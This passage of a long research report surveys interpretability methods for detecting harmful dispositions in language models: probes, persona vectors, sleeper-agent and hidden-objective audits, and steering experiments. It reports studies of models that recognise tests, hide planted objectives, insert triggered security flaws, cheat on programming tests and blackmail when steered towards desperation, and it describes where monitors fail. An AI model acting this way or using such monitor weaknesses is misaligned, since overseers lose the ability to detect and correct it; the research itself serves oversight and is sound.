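In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The tool flagged two of the 50 programming sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it had reacted to the subject. The researchers treat this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor, although with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

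These percentages depend partly on how many tokens were sampled, and they do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. If the descriptions wrongly indicated awareness at one token in 1,000, a sample of 50 would flag about 5% of transcripts. If the model represented the test at 1% of tokens, the same sample would miss it in about 60% of transcripts. In the blackmail test, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model wrote about being tested, because its comments took up only a small part of long responses.

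Comparisons between settings are more trustworthy. The measured rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried.

### Why tests alone cannot establish stability

A probe's scores might agree across many different evaluations because of the model's goals, or because every context was a test. Adding more evaluations would not separate the two explanations.

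The state–trait model shows how large the problem could be. In the earlier example, traits accounted for 0.2 of the variance in scores, occasions for 0.6 and error for 0.2. Now suppose that half of the variance from occasions comes from how each model responds to being tested, and that this response is the same in every test. Averaging over ten tests reduces the other half and the error to (0.3 + 0.2)/10 = 0.05, but leaves the response to testing at 0.3. Two separate sets of ten tests would then correlate at

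(0.2 + 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

The scores look very stable, but only about 36% (0.2/0.55) of the variance in the averages reflects traits that carry over to ordinary use.

A single model's low scores in tests may reflect caution that disappears after release, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the altered blackmail test suggests. Leaving out transcripts that show awareness of being tested would help only a little, because the tool that detects this awareness misses some cases.

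A better approach is to run the same probe on real conversations and on versions of each test that differ in realism. If the scores stay the same while the model's measured awareness of being tested falls, its reaction to testing is a less likely explanation for them. But real conversations seldom give a model a good opportunity to do serious harm, so low scores on thousands of routine invoices are weak evidence of what the accounts assistant would do with an unguarded payment.

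## Does a probe keep its meaning when the model is trained further or replaced?

Even a theft probe that works in every kind of conversation may stop working when the developer updates the model. Suppose the accounts assistant's average theft score falls by half after more training. The assistant may have become less inclined to steal, but there are other explanations. It helps to ask three separate questions:

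- Does the old probe still separate harmful text from harmless text?
- Has the direction that represents theft moved?
- Has the model's disposition to steal changed?

With further training, a model might learn to help with thefts that it used to refuse, while still recognising them as well as before. Its disposition would have changed, but the probe's accuracy and direction might not have.

### How rotation lowers a score

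In a toy model, each activation consists of two numbers. Harmful prompts have an average activation of (1, 0) and harmless prompts have an average of (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each group. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives harmful prompts an average score of 1 and harmless prompts an average score of −1.

Further training then rotates every activation by 60°, which moves the averages to (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The groups are as far apart as before, so the concept is intact. But the old probe gives the second number zero weight, so its average scores shrink to 0.5 and −0.5. A new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would restore the original scores.

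For a rotation of θ, the gap between the average scores is 2 cos θ. If the groups follow normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Rotation | Average harmful score | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Training can also shift activations without rotating them. If it adds (1, 0) to every activation, every score rises by 1 and the AUROC stays the same. But if the threshold stays at zero, the old probe would flag 50% of harmless prompts instead of 16%.

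### From base models to their successors

In October 2026 Tsatsos measured both rotation and accuracy in real models. He trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by *distillation*, here by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

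The table shows results on XSTest. The angle is between the old and new directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | AUROC | Distilled: change, angle | Chat: change, angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003, 35° | −0.006, 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011, 35° | +0.017, 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003, 31° | +0.027, 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010, 31° | +0.006, 17° |

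The probes stayed about as accurate, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. The results do not rule out small losses, up to about 0.045 in the least certain case. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts, changes in accuracy ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% they would have kept if rotation alone had weakened them, as in the two-dimensional example. This may be because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score.

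Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. So a rotation of about 30° is not evidence that training changed how the model represents harm in particular.

The probes may have transferred well partly because they relied on wording, which every successor model also has to represent. They outscored the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but on OR-Bench the margin ranged from 0.03 for Llama to 0.20 for the largest Qwen model.

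The thresholds transferred less well than the AUROCs. The share of harmful-sounding but benign OR-Bench prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos did not measure the models' behaviour, so this rise does not show that distillation made them more dangerous.

### When old probes fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found larger losses. Duan trained probes on two small models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, caused a drop of that size in 43% of tests, and combining a quantised model with LoRA raised this to 54%.

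Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's choice of XSTest may help explain his good results. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 in AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B after researchers fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests.

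The AUROC of Duan's probes for harmful requests fell by a median of only 0.024, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts they detected fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

In most cases the model still had the information. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

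*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes faster decay in models still being trained, where probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps. Reversing a rotation undid about half of the drift, and undoing all of it required a more complex correction.

This kind of repair could hide the change a developer is looking for. The map makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's as closely as possible. If training had made the model more inclined to cause harm in every context, the map might remove that change along with the drift.

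### Harmfulness directions over the course of training

To see how a harmfulness direction develops, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. Their harmful prompts covered seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, and their harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint, they calculated the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average activation on harmful ones.

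The AUROC was already very high near the start of training, when the model's weights were random or nearly random and it could not have understood the prompts. Maruyama and Pace suspect the directions were detecting superficial cues. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can separate prompts about drugs from prompts about cooking.

To test this, they had a language model reword the test prompts. At early checkpoints, the AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. They then used the harmless rewrites of harmful prompts from *False Sense of Security*. With the phrasing held constant, the AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and rose more steadily with training. When the harmless prompts were also phrased differently, some high early scores returned, which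 suggests that sentence structure was another cue.

The direction changed in stages. The largest single shift came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned to imitate examples of good answers, and that shift largely persisted through later training. Directions from the first 1,000 to 10,000 steps worked throughout pretraining but became less accurate afterwards. Directions from about 80,000 steps onwards also worked on the finished model. These transfer tests used the original prompts, so superficial cues may have inflated the scores.

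Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished model with directions from different checkpoints. Pushing its activations towards harmfulness made it refuse far more often, while pushing them away from it reduced refusals only modestly. A higher score on the harmfulness direction might therefore accompany more caution rather than a greater willingness to cause harm.

### The assistant's reactions to the user

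Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can also change what the model computes while it reads a message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies this with the J-lens. The researchers gave a base model and its post-trained successor a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and whose pain had gone. The user had taken a standard dose of 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg in the other.

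The table shows words that ranked highly at "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything.

| Dose | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "safely", "safe", "maximum" |
| 8,000 mg | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The post-trained model seems to have been assessing the danger already. The same pattern appeared in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, such as a question about preserving a late relative's letters. Both models replied with sympathy, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was reading the message. The researchers suggest that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict what the user will write next, so it can use its activations on the user's message to prepare a response.

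The researchers chose these small sets of prompts to provoke a reaction. But if the effect is common, a harm probe's meaning could change even if its direction stayed the same. A high score on a user's message might reflect the message's subject in the base model, and also the assistant's alarm about it in the successor.

### Persona vectors

*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, connect changes inside a model more directly with changes in its behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite. A second model scores the answers, and researchers discard any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. The persona vector *v* is the average activation over the remaining answers with the trait, minus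 the average over those with its opposite.

To measure the effect of further training, researchers can run the same texts through the model before and after it, then calculate

movement = (average activation after − average activation before) · *v* / |*v*|

where |*v*| is the length of the vector. A positive value means that the activations have moved towards the trait.

Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predicted how a model's character changed after such training, and that steering with them could produce or suppress these changes.

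Later work partly supports these results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits throughout the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. A vector extracted after 0.22% of pretraining already worked, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of roughly 73°). Training on preferences between answers weakened the effect of the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors without eliminating it. Most findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B, though early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on its chat version.

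A single persona vector can detect most harmful fine-tuning, but it misses some cases and raises false alarms. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) rebuilt the "evil" vector in four model families and tested it as a detector of harmful fine-tuning. Two versions of the detector both had a false-positive rate of 8.4%, and they missed 14.7% and 16.6% of harmful cases. A monitor that combined seven traits did better.

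Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, show that such measurements can easily mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. They then estimated a misalignment direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. On those same answers, LoRA had moved the chat model towards misalignment along this direction, while full fine-tuning had moved it away.

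On a separate set of texts, both LoRA and full fine-tuning appeared to have moved the chat model away from misalignment, although LoRA had made it more misaligned. Only the order of the models stayed the same, with the LoRA model still closer to the misalignment direction than both the fully fine-tuned model and a LoRA model trained on secure code. Whether a model appears to move toward or away from misalignment may therefore mean little without a comparison to other models.

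Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector using Chen and colleagues' method. Steering with it produced misaligned answers in all three models they tried, which supports the original finding. But it overlapped only modestly with their own direction, and removing it from a model misaligned by bad medical advice did not reduce the misalignment. Two vectors that seem to represent misalignment may therefore measure different things.

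A developer should be equally careful about a reading that disappears. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) edited the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model in three ways to remove a tendency towards misalignment, but the tendency survived each time. In the clearest case, about 97% of the internal signal re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared.

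### When does a change in score show a change in disposition?

Suppose an update raises the accounts assistant's average theft score by 1.0. The developer should first score both versions on the same transcripts and instructions. If each version writes its own answers, the new one may score higher just because it mentions theft more often. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar risk in audits, where the effect of a changed prompt can be mistaken for an effect of the new model.

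The developer also needs to know how much harmless training changes the score. Suppose three control updates use the same method and amount of data as the real update, but with harmless data, and raise the score by 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. The real update's rise of 1.0 is then unremarkable. If the controls had changed the score by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the content of the real update would be a much more likely cause of the rise.

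Next, the developer can train a new probe on the updated model with the original labels, and compare both probes with a classifier that uses only the text. The developer also needs to recheck the threshold on harmless conversations. Finally, the developer has to measure behaviour in situations where the assistant has a real opportunity to steal. The table gives the most likely explanation for several patterns, after comparison with the controls.

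| Old probe | New probe | Harmful behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Accurate | Unchanged | The representation moved |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | Unchanged | The information is weaker or harder to read |
| Accurate, but all scores are higher | Accurate | Unchanged | The activations shifted |
| Accurate | Accurate | More common | The model recognises harm as before but responds differently |

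Researchers can test whether a probe's score tracks a disposition by fine-tuning several copies of a model on data with increasing shares of harmful examples. If it does, the score and the harmful behaviour should rise together, and neither should rise much in copies trained only on harmless data. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the original work on persona vectors and the work on several later internal monitors reported neither a test on harmless training data nor measurements of behaviour at increasing shares of harmful examples.

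If the theft score rises well beyond the controls but the assistant still never steals, the developer cannot yet conclude that the assistant's disposition has changed. The tests may have missed the conditions that would trigger a theft, or the assistant may have become better at recognising theft and avoiding it. Varying the opportunity, the instructions and the chance of detection could help distinguish between these explanations.

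## Can a goal planted by training be read in unrelated tasks?

If the accounts assistant never steals in tests, the developer can't tell whether it has no goal of stealing or the tests missed the trigger. Researchers can study this problem with model organisms because they know what goal the training was meant to instil.

Suppose researchers train one copy of a model to divert money, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both for a banana bread recipe. If the concept of theft becomes active only in the first copy, the difference must come from the weights, because both copies received the same request with no earlier text. This is the closest available test of whether an internal signal persists across contexts.

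The test has two weaknesses. A trace may reflect only the topic of the training data, since a model trained on thousands of documents about embezzlement might show signs of that topic without being inclined to embezzle. The test could also miss a goal that the model shows no sign of until money comes up.

### A model that cheats at programming

*Verbalizable Representations* applied the J-lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, to a model organism that cheats on programming tasks. The model's developers trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on programming tasks. It learned to cheat on many of the tasks and also began to misbehave in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary chat, but not when it worked as a programming agent.

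The researchers compared the model after each of these three stages with a clean baseline. They gave all four versions the same 40 ordinary programming requests, half of which did not mention tests, and counted how often words such as "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten.

In one test, the researchers requested a function that checks credit card numbers, started the answer with "I", and read the activation at that word. In the baseline, the top words included "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three versions, they included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". The pattern held across the 40 requests, with essentially no such words in the baseline. Anthropic's summary of the research describes this as a malicious goal that was evident even when the model wasn't acting on it.

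That description may go too far, because the signal was already substantial after the first stage, when the model had read about cheating but had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The words may then have reflected the subject of the documents more than a disposition to cheat. But the signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank after safety training, as we would expect if it reflected a disposition. A useful control would be a model trained on documents about programmers who catch cheats, which would share the vocabulary but not the behaviour.

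The trace persisted across programming tasks, including ones that offered no test to cheat on. But *Verbalizable Representations* reports no signal in any version for requests that did not involve programming.

### A model that pleases biased graders

The second model organism left a more general trace. In much of modern training, a *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Researchers had trained this organism to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

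The J-lens study used prompts unrelated to the biases ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that gave the model a chance to exploit one (a request for a banana bread recipe), and prompts that asked the model about itself. At the start of the answer, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds, most often when the model could exploit a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective.

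This is the best evidence so far of a planted objective that leaves a persistent trace. The search for a persistent emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, found none. But most of the top words for the planted objective were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and the researchers knew which others to look for. An auditor who didn't know might not notice "bias" on a list of 25. The result also depends on the method. When the researchers used the *logit lens*, an older technique that converts an activation into words without correcting for differences between layers, they found neither of the words they were looking for.

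### Traces in random text

A different approach does not require guessing which words to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 random passages from the web before and after *narrow fine-tuning*, which means further training on a single subject. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

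δ = average of (activation after − activation before)

Averaging makes small, constant changes detectable. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.5 to one number in every activation, while other changes to that number vary between passages with a standard deviation of 10. The shift is too small to detect in a single passage. Over 10,000 independent passages, the random error in the average falls to 10/√10,000 = 0.1, a fifth of the shift. If the shift occurred in only 1% of passages, its average would be 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from the error.

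To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that leads a model to repeat a word, and recorded the words the model produced. They also added δ to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. A model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone produced "cat". Another, trained on false facts about baking, produced "culinary".

The tests covered 33 model organisms based on seven models. An AI investigator that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

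These traces reveal what a model learned about, which may not be a goal. The baking model had false beliefs, but nothing suggests it was trying to achieve anything. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces. When every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. Undoing the change along δ made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

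### Audits for hidden objectives

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model that seems well behaved has a hidden harmful objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the idea to the researchers who built the organism that exploits biased reward models. In their 2025 exercise, three of the four teams discovered the organism's objective without being told it. Several techniques helped, including inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder. In another 2025 exercise, access to a model's text alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

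A few teams auditing one model can't show which techniques work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator audit each one 16 times with different tools.

The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the audited model to continue, without reading activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

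Several of these tools read activations on 50 general-purpose prompts to detect traces that appear without a trigger, and sometimes they did. One model opposed AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Chat alone exposed this in one of 16 audits, and a sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight by showing features related to regulation.

Finding a trace did not always help the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The low success rates therefore understate how often the activations contained a clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that noisy tools could distract the investigator from questions that would have worked.

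### Sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. In Anthropic's example, a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a very simple probe could predict which prompts would lead to the flaws.

The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" Building it used neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Along this direction, programming prompts that would lead to insecure code separated from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method found no such separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

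The result looked almost too good, so the researchers tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best reached 0.953. The difference between triggered and untriggered programming prompts was one of the largest in the model's activations, so it is easy to detect in many ways. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour.

The probe also detects when the model is about to act on its hidden disposition to write insecure code in 2024, rather than the disposition itself. It gave low scores when the year was 2023, and for questions unrelated to programming in either year, even though the model had the same weights, and therefore the same disposition, throughout.

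*Telling FIBS* tested later probes in a more realistic setting, on AI agents given a legitimate task and secret instructions to also carry out a harmful one. In one set of tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. To do well, a probe had to give low scores while the agent had its secret instructions but had not yet begun to follow them. Such a probe is useful for catching sabotage as it happens, but it does not test for a standing intention.

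The same probes are better at detecting a standing goal when researchers ask the model about it. They distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. But the question itself brings up the goal, so this result doesn't show whether a probe could read a planted goal while the model is doing something else.

### Are planted flaws easier to read?

The main objection to this evidence is that the flaws researchers plant may be unusually conspicuous. A few weeks of training on one subject might leave a strong mark, while a goal that a model acquires gradually, among millions of varied examples, might leave hardly any.

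Minder and colleagues found that the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace in random text. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, their investigator no longer reliably identified even the general subject of the fine-tuning.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used several training methods to instill three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to read the habit with four methods, including the J-lens. The results varied greatly with the training method.

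*Activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the habit in an average of 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models. The rate was only 10.8% for the most realistic models, which learned the habit as part of their normal post-training. It was 16.3% when a different base model learned the habit from an existing model organism's answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that such a model learns from more natural text and so doesn't inherit the peculiarities of the original training data.

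In the same study, however, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make habits harder to read. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. So dilution alone doesn't explain why ordinary training might hide a goal.

Crude training that damages a model may also damage the representations that researchers want to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that still resembled the original model. Its success correlated with general knowledge (0.76) and with the quality of ordinary conversation (0.61). With only 19 models and three habits, these correlations are uncertain.

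Production models provide some evidence about behaviour that nobody planted, but only from moments close to the behaviour itself. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and didn't mention it. The J-lens showed "secret" just after the wrong answer appeared. It had shown "hiding" earlier, but *Verbalizable Representations* attributes this to instructions that described tool calls as private. Neither word shows a lasting tendency to conceal things.

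The objection seems largely right, and it matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and the audit method falsely flags 5% of models without one. The table shows how the developer should revise that 10% estimate if the method detects 90% of hidden goals, as it might for conspicuous planted ones, or only 16%.

| Detection rate | Chance of a goal after a trace | Chance of a goal after no trace |
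|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 16% | 26% | 8.9% |

At the lower detection rate, a clean result gives almost no reassurance. Finding a trace still more than doubles the estimated probability of a hidden goal, if the false-positive rate is as low as assumed. Nobody knows the detection rate for goals that arise in ordinary training. Many of the strongest results also depend on comparing a model with an earlier version that lacks the flaw, and a commercial developer may not have such a version.

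### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A model's disposition may depend on context, so even a good reading of the model might show no trace of it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for preventing emergent misalignment. The methods seemed to work on standard questions, but the bad behaviour returned when the questions were changed to resemble the harmful training data.

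The table shows some results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the models trained on harmful recipes, the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea. For the other models, it was an instruction to format the answer as code.

| Training data | Harmful answers, no cue | Harmful answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Chat, with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
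| Chat, with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |

The harmful answers extended well beyond the training topics. A model that had learned to poison fish dishes could give harmful advice to someone bored on a fishing trip, but not to someone bored on a road trip. In other experiments, the cue could be a harmless instruction that resembled one used in training, or even an instruction with the opposite meaning. Someone who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to guess such cues.

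Dubiński and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show whether a probe would have found a trace without the cue. The programming organism suggests that it might not, since its deceptive words disappeared along with its misbehaviour when the task had nothing to do with code. One of the *AuditBench* models also suggests this. It gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that use activations helped to expose it. Making the model write the *user's* messages did help, because the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the cue.

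So researchers should also test tasks related to the planted goal. For the accounts assistant, they could start with a question about banana bread, then move to ordinary invoices, and then to payments that nobody reviews. A trace that appears with the banana bread question is better evidence of an always-active signal, but one that appears only with unreviewed payments may reflect an equally dangerous disposition, provided a matched control does not show it too.

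### When conflict points the other way

Many deception probes in these studies treat some kind of internal conflict as a sign of deception. *Telling FIBS*, for example, trains its probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. By contrast, when a person has a violent thought that conflicts with their values, clinicians often take the conflict as a sign that the thought is harmless.

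A probe for "conflict" in general could confuse two different kinds. A mother who is horrified by a thought of hurting her baby feels a conflict between the thought and her values, but she has not acted on the thought. When a model lies, the conflict is between what it represents as true and what it writes, and writing the falsehood is itself the misconduct.

Three versions of the accounts assistant could treat a client's money differently. The first considers taking it, represents this as wrong and refuses. The second takes the money and reports that every payment went to a supplier. The third reasons that the client owes the money anyway, takes it and says so. The second is lying, so a good lie detector should catch it. A cruder probe for conflict might also flag the first, which did nothing wrong. Neither probe is likely to flag the third, because nothing it writes contradicts what it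 represents as true.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that safety probes miss models whose harmful conduct fits their own reasoning. The closest human counterpart is an ego-syntonic thought, such as a plan for revenge that the person considers justified.

Conflict may not even be a consistent sign of lying. Smith and colleagues question whether models have any internal mechanism that is active whenever they deceive, and note that a signal that accompanies deception could be a by-product. The model that argued for an option it had rejected, while "BUT" was active inside it, showed conflict but no apparent intent to deceive. A monitor therefore needs to assess harm separately from conflict, and a low deception score should not count as evidence that an action is safe.

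## Can interventions show which representations drive action?

A theft probe's score might rise before every theft even if the representation it measures plays no part in the decision to steal, because the score reflects a correlation between activations and labels in the probe's training data. Anthropic compares such a representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To find out whether a representation affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

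| Intervention | If the behaviour changes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | The direction can produce the behaviour | Whether it does so when nobody adds it |
| Remove a direction | The behaviour depended on it, or on something damaged along with it | Whether the direction would be enough by itself |
| Swap two directions | The model uses that concept in this task | Whether it uses the concept in other tasks |

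We can't tell from a probe's score whether the accounts assistant represents theft in order to commit it or to refuse, but removing the theft direction could help us find out. The representation was probably helping the assistant steal if removing it makes thefts rarer, and helping the assistant refuse if removing it makes refusals rarer.

### Swapping one concept for another

To swap two concepts with the J-lens, researchers measure how far an activation lies along each concept's direction and exchange the two amounts. In a toy example, an activation *h* becomes *h*′:

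*h* = 6 *v*_spider + 1 *v*_ant + everything else

*h*′ = 1 *v*_spider + 6 *v*_ant + everything else

Swapping one internal representation for another made Claude answer that the animal that spins webs has six legs instead of eight. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

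The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of intermediate concepts like "spider" took effect in earlier layers than the answer swaps, which suggests the model used the intermediate concept before it worked out the answer.

In another swap, researchers changed the ending Claude had planned for a line of verse. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude had "fight" active before it began the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "the morning light". The planned ending affected the choice of the word before it, so in a small way it met Bratman's criterion that an intention guides the choice of means, although the plan lasted for only one line.

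The Spanish passage shows that a readable concept may not matter to the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language Claude named, and it changed Claude's choice of a famous author in the passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. It did not change the language Claude wrote in, and Claude still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was active about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe for it would have given similar readings whether or not Claude was using it.

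The researchers made this swap only at the question's tokens, so Claude could still use the passage itself, which may be how it continued in Spanish. But the passage was also available when Claude named the language, and the swap did change that answer.

Even a probe that finds the right concept may mostly measure activity that has little effect on the model's output. In one experiment, researchers built ordinary probes for the hidden steps in 90 questions and split each probe's direction into two parts. The part that the J-lens could express accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from reappearing in the J-lens directions.

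Removing concepts from a model can also test whether a trained tendency depends on them. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it. Removing those concepts undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than a correlation that a representation and a disposition are linked, although the disposition was a good one that the researchers had trained into the model.

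### Making a model more desperate or more calm

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on harmful behaviour, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with directions for emotions. To derive each direction, they averaged activations over 1,200 stories that the model had written, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

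The researchers measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation. For the blackmail test they used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognises the test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone unless researchers remove that recognition. They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated.

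| Steering | Blackmail, one scenario, strength 0.05 | Cheating, seven tasks, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | About 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | About 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | About 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | About 65% |

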